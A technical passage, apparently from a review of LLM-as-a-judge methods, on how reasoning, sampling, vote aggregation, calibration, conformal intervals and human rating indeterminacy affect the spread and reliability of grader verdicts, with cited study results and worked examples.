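$$\mathrm{Var}(v \mid x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathrm{Var}(v \mid x, r)\big]}_{\text{within traces}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_r\big(\mathbb{E}[v \mid x, r]\big)}_{\text{between traces}}$$

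If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the total variance for the first solution is 0.222, of which 0.020 is within traces and 0.203 is between them (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). The log-probabilities from one run reflect only the variance within traces, which is 9% of the total for this solution.

A grader that gives its verdict immediately has no variance between traces, so a single reading shows its full spread. But that spread isn't a substitute for the marginal distribution of a grader that reasons, because without reasoning the grader may miss the doubtful step and give both solutions a probability of 0.90.

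The same can happen with scores. If answer C's distribution came from a grader that reasons first, 60% of the reasoning traces might end in a near-certain 5 and the rest in a near-certain 1. The expected score from one run would then be about 5 or about 1, and only an average over many runs would be close to 3.40.

### How much spread disappears

Wang, Zhang and Choi measured how reasoning changes the spread of a grader's scores. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, reasoning lowered the average standard deviation from 0.103 to 0.039, or from about 0.4 to about 0.16 points on a five-point scale.

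Wang, Zhang and Choi call this effect sharpening. An explanation that ends by calling an answer "mostly correct with one minor omission" practically determines the score, so little uncertainty remains when the model generates the score token.

The experiment used one greedy trace per item, so the 0.039 includes only the spread within that trace. Variation between traces may have replaced some or all of the lost spread, but the experiment didn't measure that variation.

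The loss especially affects expected scores, because the mean breaks ties using the probability on neighbouring scores. Skipping the reasoning produced better results in 30 of 40 cases where graders gave scores and the pipeline took the mean. But smaller models needed the reasoning when choosing directly between two answers. Wang, Zhang and Choi tried only one prompt per setting, so a different request for reasoning might have changed some of these results.

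### When reasoning makes verdicts more accurate

Later experiments with models trained to reason found large benefits. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without reasoning. The models chose the better of two RewardBench answers, and saw each pair in both orders. These are the accuracies for the largest of the three, with 4 billion parameters:

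| Type of question | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Maths and coding | 77.1% | 96.1% |

Reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 points for every model size, averaged over the four categories. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it took 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation. The model also became less sensitive to the order of the answers. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, swapping the answers left its verdict unchanged 91% of the time with reasoning and 83% without.

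Voting over several direct verdicts was a poor substitute for reasoning. It took three times as much computation as a single verdict and raised the same model's average accuracy by only 0.9 points. The small gain makes sense because the votes all come from one distribution, so counting more of them mainly shows which verdict is most probable. If the grader is more likely than not to miss an error, more votes will usually give the same wrong verdict.

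Reasoning can also turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. On the difficult chat questions, 22.5% of verdicts were correct only with reasoning and 4.0% only without it. On ordinary chat, the shares were 2.7% and 1.8%, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

For safety questions, a detailed rubric was more useful than reasoning. It raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 95.3%, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model also did better with the rubric. The smallest model didn't, and its accuracy stayed below 50% with either method.

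*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the answer pairs in JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. The gains from reasoning were largest in maths and coding. They were small on safety and knowledge questions, where reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy. In the individual cases the researchers examined, reasoning helped when the grader had to check intermediate steps, made little difference when the better answer was obvious, and did harm when the grader brought in irrelevant considerations.

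They also trained a router that decides for each comparison whether the grader should reason, to get as many correct verdicts as possible within a token budget. Because the mix of questions can change after training, they optimised the router for the worst mix within a set distance of the training data.

The newest evidence suggests that the amount of reasoning matters too. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) used models from the GPT-5.6 family to grade each step taken by AI agents that operate a computer. The graders generally did better at higher reasoning effort, but sometimes did better with no reasoning than with a little. More effort made two of the models worse at judging whether an agent's next subgoal was feasible, because they overestimated what was possible.

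Explanations can affect consistency as well as accuracy. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that graders mostly became less consistent when they gave no explanation before the verdict. Qwen3-30B's consistency fell the most, while DeepSeek-V3's held steady and sometimes improved on difficult items.

These results conflict less with those of Wang, Zhang and Choi than they may seem to. Both Qwen3 experiments measured the accuracy of final verdicts on pairs of answers, and Wang, Zhang and Choi also found that small models needed to reason for such verdicts. The evidence against reasoning comes from expected scores, which neither Qwen3 experiment tested. The models also differ, since Qwen3 was trained to reason, while GPT-4o writes an explanation only when prompted to. Reasoning is therefore a sensible default for comparisons that require checking, such as those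 involving maths or code. To rank answers by expected score, a developer should test the grader with and without reasoning.

### Sampling several traces

A pipeline can recover the spread between traces by running the grader several times at a temperature above zero. It can then combine the results in three main ways, shown here for one run of each trace about the first maths solution:

| Method | Result | What it preserves |
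|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | pass | the most common verdict |
| Average of the verdicts | 0.67 | an estimate of the marginal probability |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.67 | a slightly more precise estimate |

All three methods take about the same amount of compute, because the grader uses most of its tokens on the reasoning. Generating ten traces takes roughly ten times as much compute as generating one.

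A majority vote makes the verdict more repeatable but discards how close the vote was. A single run passes the first solution 67% of the time, and a majority vote of 11 runs passes it 88% of the time. With enough runs, the vote would almost always pass it, although a third of the traces would still end in a fail. That may be acceptable if both errors are equally bad, but a pipeline with a threshold of 0.9 needs the vote share.

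Averaging the probabilities instead of the verdicts removes only the variance within traces, so it helps more on some items than others. With ten traces, the standard error for the first solution falls only from 0.149 to 0.142, because nearly all the variance is between traces. For the second solution, it falls from 0.044 to 0.003. Log-probabilities are useful for telling a 0.98 from a 0.999, but they do little to show whether the grader would reach a different verdict in another trace. This is convenient for developers, since reasoning models often don't return log-probabilities.

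If the pipeline stores the probability after each trace, users can later calculate both parts of the variance. To counter position bias, the pipeline can show the answers in one order for half the traces and in the reverse order for the rest. It should record the order used for each trace, because otherwise a preference for the first answer will look like ordinary disagreement between traces.

Averaging can also make scores more accurate. Let $\hat{y}_r$ be the expected score after trace $r$, $\bar{y}$ its average over all traces, and $y$ the score a human would give. The expected squared error of a single run is

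$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{y}_r - y)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(y) + \big(\bar{y} - \mathbb{E}[y]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_r(\hat{y}_r)$$

The first term is disagreement among human raters, the second is the grader's bias, and the third is the variance between traces. Averaging $K$ independent traces divides the third term by $K$ and leaves the other two unchanged. If answer C's score comes entirely from the trace, the variance between traces is 3.84 for one run and 0.38 for the average of ten.

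The formula assumes that the trace and the human score are independent once the prompt is fixed. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption in a proof. The assumption is reasonable for a grader that works only from its prompt, because the trace cannot contain new evidence about the answer. Reasoning helps such a grader use the evidence it already has.

Calibrating the probability from a single trace can't replace sampling. A calibration map turns every 0.99 into the same number, such as 0.85, so the two maths solutions still get the same probability. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) proposes estimating a reasoning grader's uncertainty from its internal activations, which takes less compute than sampling.

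### Votes that include ties

Combining votes is harder when the grader can call a tie, because small changes to the prompt can change how often it does so. In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare pairs of translations that human raters considered equally good. The model called a tie in 12.4%, 21.3% or 37.6% of cases, depending on which of three slightly different prompts it received.

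Removing the tie option isn't a good solution, because a forced choice brings out position bias. When Gemini had to pick a winner, it chose the first translation 385 times and the second 287 times. When it could call a tie, it did so 253 times and split the rest 220 to 199. The gap fell from 14.6% to 5.0% of the verdicts that named a winner. (The paper gives 3.1% for the second figure, which includes the ties in the denominator.)

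Dadkhahi and colleagues developed a method that learns from labelled examples how to interpret a particular pattern of votes. It samples $n$ traces and counts the votes for the first answer ($c_+$), for the second ($c_-$) and for a tie ($c_0$). It then calculates two numbers:

$$s = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{c_+ + 1}{c_- + 1}, \qquad t = \ln\frac{c_0 + 1}{n + 1}$$

The first measures how far one answer is ahead, and the second rises with the share of ties. Adding 1 to each count avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The method turns these numbers into probabilities with a model that the statistician Roger Davidson published in 1970 for comparisons with ties:

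$$p_+ = \frac{e^{u}}{Z}, \quad p_- = \frac{e^{-u}}{Z}, \quad p_0 = \frac{e^{\eta}}{Z}, \qquad u = \beta s, \quad \eta = \eta_0 + \gamma t$$

Here $Z$ makes the three probabilities sum to 1. The labelled examples determine $\beta$, $\eta_0$ and $\gamma$. A small $\beta$ means that even a clear lead is weak evidence, much like a high temperature in temperature scaling. The value of $\eta_0$ sets how common ties are overall, and $\gamma$ sets how much weight the grader's own tie votes get.

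The method then picks the verdict with the lowest expected absolute error. Mistaking a win for a loss counts as an error of 2, and confusing either with a tie counts as 1. As with scores, the best choice is the median, so an answer wins only if its probability of winning is more than half.

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and $\eta = 0$, and none of nine votes is a tie. A majority vote treats 5 to 4 and 9 to 0 alike, but this method doesn't:

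| Votes | First wins | Tie | Second wins | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.30 | tie |
| 7 to 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 | first wins, narrowly |
| 9 to 0 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 | first wins |

The method can therefore produce a tie even if the grader never produced one. In the middle row, the unrounded probability is 0.503, just enough for a win.

Dadkhahi and colleagues tested the method on two translation tasks and six tasks from RewardBench 2, using 5% of the items for calibration. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash's combined verdict matched the reference verdict on five of the eight tasks:

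| Task | Majority, 4 votes | Majority, 12 votes | Calibrated, 4 votes | Calibrated, 12 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 44.2% | 46.7% | 51.0% | 51.6% |
| Chinese–English translation | 51.5% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 60.7% |
| Factuality | 45.0% | 42.4% | 53.6% | 56.6% |
| Maths | 65.8% | 63.5% | 70.9% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 65.0% | 63.0% | 69.1% | 72.3% |

The calibrated method did better than majority voting on all eight tasks, and it also did better with two other graders on the RewardBench 2 tasks. On Chinese–English translation with 12 votes, it agreed with the majority of the other human raters more often than seven of the eight individual raters did. Weighting the votes by probability added little, because each trace almost completely determined its verdict.

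Extra votes made the majority verdict slightly worse on the last three tasks in the table. This can happen if the grader names a winner in many cases where the reference is a tie, because more votes then make the wrong verdict more certain.

The comparison favours the calibrated method in one respect, because that method uses labels to learn how common ties are, while majority voting uses no labels. In the RewardBench 2 tasks, Dadkhahi and colleagues counted any two rejected answers as a tie, even though one can be much worse than the other. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning this convention. The fitted values also transferred poorly between the translation and RewardBench 2 tasks, so a new kind of task needs its own labels. About 60 to 80 labels were enough for most of the benefit.

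### TRACT: training a grader to reason and then score

A developer who can fine-tune a grader can train it to give a good expected score after a single trace. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, did this for scores from 1 to 5. Ordinary fine-tuning uses cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the correct token. If the correct score is 1, putting the remaining probability on 5 costs no more than putting it on 2. TRACT adds the squared error of the expected score:

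$$\ell = \lambda\Big(\sum_{s=1}^{5} s\,p(s \mid x, r) - y\Big)^2 - \log p(r, y \mid x)$$

Here $y$ is the correct score and $\lambda$, which was 1 in the main experiments, is the weight of the squared error. The second term is the usual cross-entropy, which trains the model to write the trace and the correct score.

Chiang and colleagues first train the model on about 100,000 examples with traces and scores by GPT-4. The model then writes its own trace and score for each example. They keep the new traces but replace the model's scores with GPT-4's original ones, then train a fresh copy of the starting model on these pairs.

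The second stage is necessary because the model learns from GPT-4's traces in the first stage but has to use its own when it grades. After the first stage, the typical error on the training examples was 0.12 points when the model read GPT-4's traces and 0.63 when it read its own. After the second stage, the error was 0.45 whether the model read the traces used for training or newly written ones.

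The first model had probably learned to copy the score that GPT-4's trace implied. In the second stage, a trace sometimes implies the wrong score, so training penalises copying it. This may teach the model to keep some probability on other scores after reasoning, though Chiang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The table shows the average correlation with the reference scores on four test sets, with Mistral-7B as the starting model. RAFT is the method that trains on squared error without reasoning.

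| Training loss | Traces used for training | Verdict | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | none | decoded score | 0.488 |
| Cross-entropy | GPT-4's | decoded score | 0.557 |
| Cross-entropy | the model's own | decoded score | 0.521 |
| Cross-entropy | the model's own | expected score | 0.617 |
| Squared error (RAFT) | none | expected score | 0.623 |
| TRACT, first stage only | GPT-4's | expected score | 0.556 |
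| TRACT | the model's own | expected score | 0.650 |

The third and fourth rows use the same training and differ only in how the verdict is read. Using the expected score raised the correlation by 0.096, so averaging can still help after reasoning. Some of this gain may come from removing sampling noise, since Chiang and colleagues describe standard decoding as drawing the trace and score at random.

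Reasoning itself added less. TRACT's correlation was only 0.027 higher than RAFT's, and most of the difference came from MT-Bench, where the correlation rose from 0.483 to 0.555. On the test set most similar to the training data, the two methods were practically equal. GPT-4 wrote the scores in the training data, so a high correlation on that test set shows agreement with GPT-4 and not necessarily with people.

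Averaging over more traces improved the model trained with cross-entropy on GPT-4's traces but barely changed TRACT's results, probably because TRACT's expected scores vary little from one trace to the next. Even with one trace, TRACT did better than the cross-entropy model did with several.

*REAL* extends this approach with reinforcement learning. The model writes several traces for each item, and training makes those that lead to accurate expected scores more likely. Training also adjusts the score probabilities directly. The reward depends on the size of the error, not only on whether the score matches exactly. With Qwen3-32B, the correlation with the reference scores was 0.084 higher than after supervised fine-tuning and 0.183 higher than for the original model.

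Zhang, Chen and colleagues also prove that the prediction with the lowest squared error has the highest possible correlation with the reference scores. But this squared error depends only on the distribution's mean, and a confident distribution can have the same mean as a divided one. The cross-entropy term in both methods penalises a divided distribution, but neither a low squared error nor a high correlation shows that the remaining spread is realistic.

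## Whether a grader's spread of probabilities measures real uncertainty

Storing the whole verdict distribution is useful only if its spread tracks something outside the grader, such as the chance that the verdict is wrong or how much competent people would disagree about the item. These are different things. Graders can miss a subtle error in a proof even though every expert would agree about it, and people can disagree about a joke without anyone making a mistake.

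### What a probability of 50% can mean

Suppose a grader gives "toxic" a probability of 0.50 for each of these invented comments:

| Comment | How people label it | Source of the 50% | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insult in unfamiliar slang | everyone says toxic | the grader doesn't know the slang | a better grader or a glossary |
| A slur quoted in order to criticise it | depends on how they read the rubric | the rubric doesn't mention quotations | a rule about quotations |
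| A crude joke between friends | half say toxic, even with a detailed rubric | the population is divided | none; report the split |

A developer can partly separate these cases by changing the prompt. If explaining the slang moves the probability to 0.98, the grader lacked knowledge. If adding a rule about quotations moves it, the rubric was vague. If the probability stays at 0.50 after both changes, the population may be divided, but the grader may still be missing something, so the developer needs ratings from several people to tell.

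### How a grader can be confidently wrong

A verdict distribution shows the probabilities the model assigns to the possible next tokens, but it doesn't measure uncertainty about whether the model learned the right probabilities.

Suppose a grader compares a long answer with a short one, and the content alone would justify log-odds of −1 that the long answer is better, a probability of 27%. If a bias toward length adds 4, the log-odds become 3 and the probability 95%. The bias makes the grader favor the wrong answer, and a stronger bias would make it even more confident.

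### How well the spread predicts errors

In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) tested several uncertainty measures on panels of 5 to 17 graders that chose between two options. One is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the most likely verdict. The table shows how well MSP separated wrong majority verdicts from correct ones, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

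| Benchmark | Majority verdicts that were wrong | AUROC of MSP | Wrong verdicts in the half MSP rated safest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 0.647 | 24.1% |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 0.718 | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 0.693 | 12.9% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 0.498 | 38.1% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 0.603 | 17.0% |

On the three large benchmarks, the safest half had between 30% and 52% fewer errors than the whole set, so the probabilities carry information about errors there, but they carried none on LLMBar. LLMBar tests whether graders can recognise which answer follows an instruction, and its creators wrote many of the wrong answers to look attractive. A grader misled by such an answer can prefer it with high confidence. LLMBar and LLMEval² are small, though, with only 83 and 40 test items per trial.

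### Internal activations, stated confidence and repeated runs

In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, researchers at Meta used a linear probe to estimate the chance of error from the grader's internal activations. The probe calculates a weighted sum of the activations at the last token. The researchers fitted the weights on verdicts they knew to be right or wrong, minimising the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

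They compared the probe with the grader's stated confidence and with the share of ten runs, sampled at temperature 0.7, that gave the most common verdict. They trained the probe on answer pairs from PPE, which has two parts. In one part, the correct verdict is the objectively right answer, and in the other it is the answer a person preferred. The training data did not include JudgeBench or RewardBench. The table shows the expected calibration error for two of the graders (lower is better).

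| Test set | Grader | Stated confidence | Share of ten runs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, right answers | Llama 70B | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| PPE, right answers | Qwen 32B | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| PPE, preferences | Llama 70B | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| PPE, preferences | Qwen 32B | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench | Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench | Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
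| RewardBench | Llama 70B | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| RewardBench | Qwen 32B | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The share of ten runs that give each verdict matters most for a grader that reasons, because repeated runs capture how the verdict varies between reasoning traces. Even then, the uncertainty implied by this share was often far from the actual error rate. On JudgeBench, the Llama grader was generally overconfident and the Qwen grader could be underconfident, so no single correction works for both.

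Part of the error comes from using only ten runs. If a grader's traces split exactly evenly between two verdicts, the larger share in ten runs averages 62% rather than 50%. But this effect is much smaller for lopsided splits, so it can't explain an average gap of 22 points for a grader that usually gives the same verdict.

The probe had the advantage of training on thousands of labelled verdicts, while the other two methods apparently used no labels. A calibration map fitted to the same labels would probably have narrowed the gap. Calibration error also doesn't measure how well a method identifies the grader's mistakes, since a method that assigned every verdict a confidence equal to the grader's average accuracy would have zero calibration error. The researchers do report that the probe's most confident verdicts were more accurate than those of the other methods, although there were fewer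 of them.

On RewardBench, where the graders were more accurate, the probe's estimates were too low. The researchers attribute this to the probe being conservative, and note that overconfidence does little harm on an easy test. The probe may also have learned how often the grader was right on PPE, which would make this the same problem as applying a calibration map to a new task. A probe takes about a tenth of the computation of ten runs, but it requires access to the model's activations, which commercial interfaces don't provide.

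If 60% of people prefer one answer, even a perfect grader will match a randomly chosen person only 60% of the time. A probability calibrated on preference data therefore reflects both human disagreement and the grader's mistakes, and one preference per item isn't enough to separate them.

### Intervals with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a grader's scores into intervals. For a chosen $\alpha$, the interval contains the human score with probability at least $1-\alpha$, even if the grader's probabilities are badly calibrated.

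The basic version needs $n$ items with human scores. For each one, the developer calculates the absolute difference between the expected score and the human score, then sorts these differences from smallest to largest. The value $\hat{q}$ is the one at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the interval for a new item is its expected score plus or minus $\hat{q}$. With 99 labelled items and $\alpha = 0.1$, $\hat{q}$ is the 90th smallest difference. If the new item comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its difference is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, which puts the human score inside the interval.

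If $\hat{q}$ is 1.2, the intervals for the running example are those in the second column below. They all have the same width before the ends of the scale cut them off, because this version ignores the spread. A second version divides each difference by the standard deviation of the verdict distribution before sorting, then multiplies the result by the new item's standard deviation. The last column assumes a multiplier of 1.5 for the second version.

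| Answer | Fixed width | Width based on the spread |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.75 to 5 | 2.84 to 5 |
| B | 2.20 to 4.60 | 2.02 to 4.78 |
| C | 2.20 to 4.60 | 1 to 5 |

If people really give answer C only 1s and 5s, its fixed-width interval never contains their score. The guarantee can still hold, because it applies to all items together, and the intervals for other answers can contain the score often enough to offset the misses on answers like C.

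The guarantee would also hold if the standard deviations were random numbers, so reaching 90% coverage is no evidence that a grader's spread measures real uncertainty. Better evidence would be that the second version gives narrower intervals on average, or that it covers about 90% of human scores both where the spread is small and where it is large.

The midpoint of an interval can serve as a single score. With the two versions above, it equals the expected score, except where the scale cuts the interval off. The midpoint adds information when the developer uses labelled data to estimate the two ends separately, but that information comes from the labels, not from the grader's spread. For example, if people give scores from 2 to 4 to most answers that a lenient grader scores near 4, the interval runs from 2 to 4 and its midpoint, 3, corrects the leniency.

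### Comparing the spread with human disagreement

A fair comparison needs many human ratings per item, because a few ratings give only a rough picture of how people disagree. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) used 348 pairs of English sentences from BLiMP, a grammar benchmark. About 20 people had judged which sentence in each pair was more natural. When Tang and Qu randomly split these judges into two halves, the rank correlation between the halves' results was only 0.537.

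Standard formulas from test theory give a rough upper limit on the correlation that a grader could reach. If $r_1$ is the reliability of a single judge, the reliability of the average of $k$ judges is

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}$$

and no predictor should correlate with that average at more than about $\sqrt{R_k}$. The figure of 0.537 for groups of ten implies an $r_1$ of about 0.10. A grader that knew exactly how all English speakers would split could then reach a correlation of about 0.84 with the results from 20 judges, but only about 0.5 with those from three. People agreed about most of these pairs, which lowers the reliability, so the limits would be higher on a more varied set. Still, a weak correlation with human disagreement may simply mean that there were too few raters.

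A grader's spread can correlate strongly with human disagreement and still be too small. If its standard deviation is always a fifth of the human one, the correlation is perfect, but the grader greatly understates the disagreement. This is a realistic concern for graders that reason, since Wang, Zhang and Choi found that a single reasoning trace leaves little spread. A developer should therefore compare the grader's average spread with the human average, as well as checking the correlation.

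### When several ratings are reasonable

Human labels can also be misleading when a person finds more than one of them reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this condition rating indeterminacy. (The paper is the final version of the one on missing gold labels cited at the start, with a new title and new figures.)

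When several labels seem reasonable to a rater, a forced choice reflects both the rater's view of the item and how the rater tends to resolve doubt. Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking instead for a response set, which contains every label the rater considers reasonable.

In this invented example for one comment, the numbers are shares of raters for people and shares of repeated runs for the graders.

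| | Only "toxic" reasonable | Both reasonable | Only "not toxic" reasonable | Picks "toxic" when forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Grader X | 10% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Grader Y | 20% | 0% | 80% | 20% |

People who find both labels reasonable pick "toxic" 20% of the time, so the overall rate of "toxic" labels is 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.20. Grader X has the same views but picks "toxic" in 80% of doubtful cases, so its overall rate is 0.50. When only one label is allowed, grader Y matches people perfectly and X looks poor.

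Suppose a filter removes a comment if at least half of raters consider "toxic" reasonable. The share is 60% for people and for grader X, so the filter removes the comment. It is only 20% for grader Y, which looked perfect, so the filter wrongly keeps the comment.

More forced labels wouldn't reveal this. If $\theta_t$ is the share that finds only "toxic" reasonable, $\theta_b$ the share that finds both reasonable, and $f$ the chance of picking "toxic" when in doubt, then

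$$P(\text{picks toxic}) = \theta_t + f\,\theta_b$$

Forced labels measure only the left side of the equation. Even if $f$ is known to be 0.2, a result of 0.20 fits both $\theta_t = 0.10$ with $\theta_b = 0.50$ and $\theta_t = 0.20$ with $\theta_b = 0$. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced labels determine the response sets only if every possible view has its own option. Adding a "maybe" option, with an instruction to use it whenever both labels are reasonable, meets this condition.

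The same problem affects a grader's log-probabilities, because the verdict token is a forced choice. You can't tell from Grader X's probability of 0.50 for "toxic" that half of its runs would accept either label. A developer could ask the grader separately whether the comment could reasonably count as toxic and whether it could reasonably count as not toxic, and store both probabilities. The two needn't add up to 1, and for the people in the example they would be 0.60 and 0.90.

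### How often forced labels select the wrong grader

Guerdan and colleagues tested validation methods on eleven rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual accuracy. For each method, they picked the grader that agreed best with human ratings and measured how well it performed a practical job, such as filtering. In the final version of the paper, which tested nine commercial models, graders selected with forced labels performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

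In an earlier version with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on toxicity by agreement with forced labels and Mistral Small ranked seventh, but Mistral Small ranked first by response sets. The researchers chose comments for this task because they divided human raters, so the reversal is probably larger than it would be on ordinary comments.

The graders differed in how they chose a label when they would have accepted either. The researchers asked each grader for a forced choice and a response set ten times per item at temperature 1, and estimated $\beta$, the chance that a rater who picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. In the invented example, $\beta$ is 0.5 for people, 0.2 for grader X and 0 for grader Y. When the real graders judged whether summaries were fluent, $\beta$ ranged from 0.1 to 0.53.

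The experiment's evidence about people is weaker. The datasets contained only forced labels, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated people's response sets by trying different values of $\beta$ within the range they had found for the graders. They used one value for all items in a task and assumed that people who picked the positive label had no doubts. The results therefore show how much damage forced labels can do if people resemble the graders in this respect, but not how often people find several labels reasonable.

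The choice of agreement measure also matters. The best measure based on forced labels was KL divergence, which compares the full distribution of human labels with the grader's. It did almost as well as response sets until $\beta$ for people reached about 0.2 to 0.3, while measures that reduce each item to one correct label did worse even at low values of $\beta$. KL divergence changes when the two distributions are swapped, and the earlier version is inconsistent about which direction works. The main text recommends measuring from the human distribution to the grader's, but a caption in the appendix reports that this direction performs poorly, so developers should check both directions on their own data.

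Response sets may not be needed for every item. In the same simulation, Guerdan and colleagues paired forced labels with simulated response sets for a small sample, used the pairs to estimate $\beta$, and applied the estimate to the rest of the forced labels. This worked almost as well as using complete response sets. The sample was 100 paired ratings according to the main text, but 200 according to the appendix.

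### High agreement can hide missed errors

Agreement with human labels is also easy to achieve when nearly all items have the same correct verdict. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) analysed about 541,000 verdicts from 21 graders. They criticise the usual measure, exact-match agreement, for not correcting for chance, and conclude that it systematically overstates how well graders tell good answers from bad ones.

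For example, Tang and Qu used graders to check the labels of BLiMP, where one sentence in each pair is supposed to be acceptable and the other not. In 19 of the 348 pairs, no more than half of the human judges had chosen the intended sentence, so a good checker should flag those pairs. Three graders checked every pair at temperature zero, either by choosing the better sentence or by rating each sentence separately from 1 to 5. The table compares the graders with small groups of human judges, using the remaining judges as the standard.

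| Checker | Agreement with the majority | Doubtful labels found | Flags that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% | 16% |
| Five people | 93.4% | 44% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, choice | 95.3% | 9% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ratings | 90.1% | 39% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, choice | 94.0% | 20% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ratings | 82.7% | 52% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Luna, choice | 93.7% | 17% | 21% |
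| GPT-6 Luna, ratings | 81.2% | 38% | 9% |

All three graders agreed with the majority more often than five people did when they had to choose, but they found far fewer of the doubtful labels than one person did. A program that accepted every label without reading the sentences would reach about 95% agreement and find none of the doubtful ones.

Rating the sentences separately found more doubtful labels but also raised many more false alarms. Part of the difference comes from ties. Tang and Qu flagged a pair if the intended sentence did not get the higher rating, so two sentences that both got a 5 counted as a problem. A forced choice can't produce a tie, and it hides the cases where the grader barely preferred one sentence. The probability behind each choice might have helped, although Tang and Qu didn't test this. A developer could flag every pair where the intended sentence got a probability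 below, say, 0.9.

The percentages of doubtful labels found are imprecise because there were only 19 such labels. On a larger French set with 112 doubtful labels among 1,693 pairs, the forced-choice graders found between 38% and 46% of them, closer to the 50% that one person found.

### Why agreement between graders can overstate certainty

Developers often run several graders and treat their agreement as a sign that the verdict is right. This works if the graders make different mistakes. Suppose each is right 80% of the time. In the second column of this table, their errors are independent. In the third, a feature such as length misleads all of them on 15% of items, and each is independently right on 94% of the rest, so each is still right 80% of the time.

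| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| One grader is right | 80% | 80% |
| Majority of 3 is right | 90% | 84% |
| Majority of 17 is right | 99.7% | 85% |
| Verdict is right when 3 agree | 98% | 82% |

With shared errors, a unanimous verdict from three graders is hardly more reliable than a single grader's verdict, and no panel of any size can exceed 85%. For average scores, a similar calculation gives the number of independent graders that a panel is worth. If every pair of graders has errors with correlation $\rho$, then $n$ graders are worth

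$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, 17 graders are worth 1.9, and adding more can never take the number above 2.

Real panels show signs of shared errors. On the MMLU questions in Ba and colleagues' experiment, the majority of 17 graders was wrong 23% of the time. If the graders had made independent errors, the majority would have been wrong less often than that, even if each grader had been right only 60% of the time. Shared errors can come from similar training data or from questions that are hard for every model.

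In Tang and Qu's experiment, larger groups of people were better checkers. The share of their flags that were justified doubled from 16% for one person to 32% for five. A majority vote of the three forced-choice graders found only 11% of the doubtful labels, and 29% of its flags were justified, which was between the shares for the best and worst of the three.

The graders also shared errors with the models that the benchmark is meant to test. Tang and Qu ran ten open models with up to 9 billion parameters on the English and French pairs. Among pairs whose label most people supported, the models' accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on those that Gemini's ratings had flagged than on the others. A gap in the same direction appeared for all 70 combinations of a model and a checking method, and later in a Dutch dataset, where it was 13.4 points.

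Difficult pairs might confuse anyone, so Tang and Qu also examined the pairs that a single person had flagged. These were harder for the models too, but the gap was 13.7 points, smaller than for any of the seven checking methods in the main test.

Removing the pairs that Gemini flagged raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random changed nothing. In the French set, this filter removed 426 pairs, but only 85 of them had doubtful labels. The models' ranking barely changed, but all of them looked better than they were. Discarding items because graders disagree with the label may therefore remove evidence of the weaknesses the benchmark was supposed to measure.

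### Estimating the risk of a single verdict

Ba and colleagues developed a risk score for individual panel verdicts, called SCUR, that requires no labels. It starts from each grader's log-probabilities for the two options, under the original prompt and, where available, with changes such as a different answer order or a stricter rubric. A statistical model splits the log-odds into several parts:

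$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{ijc}) = a_j q_i + b_j + \delta_c + \kappa_{jc} + \varepsilon_{ijc}$$

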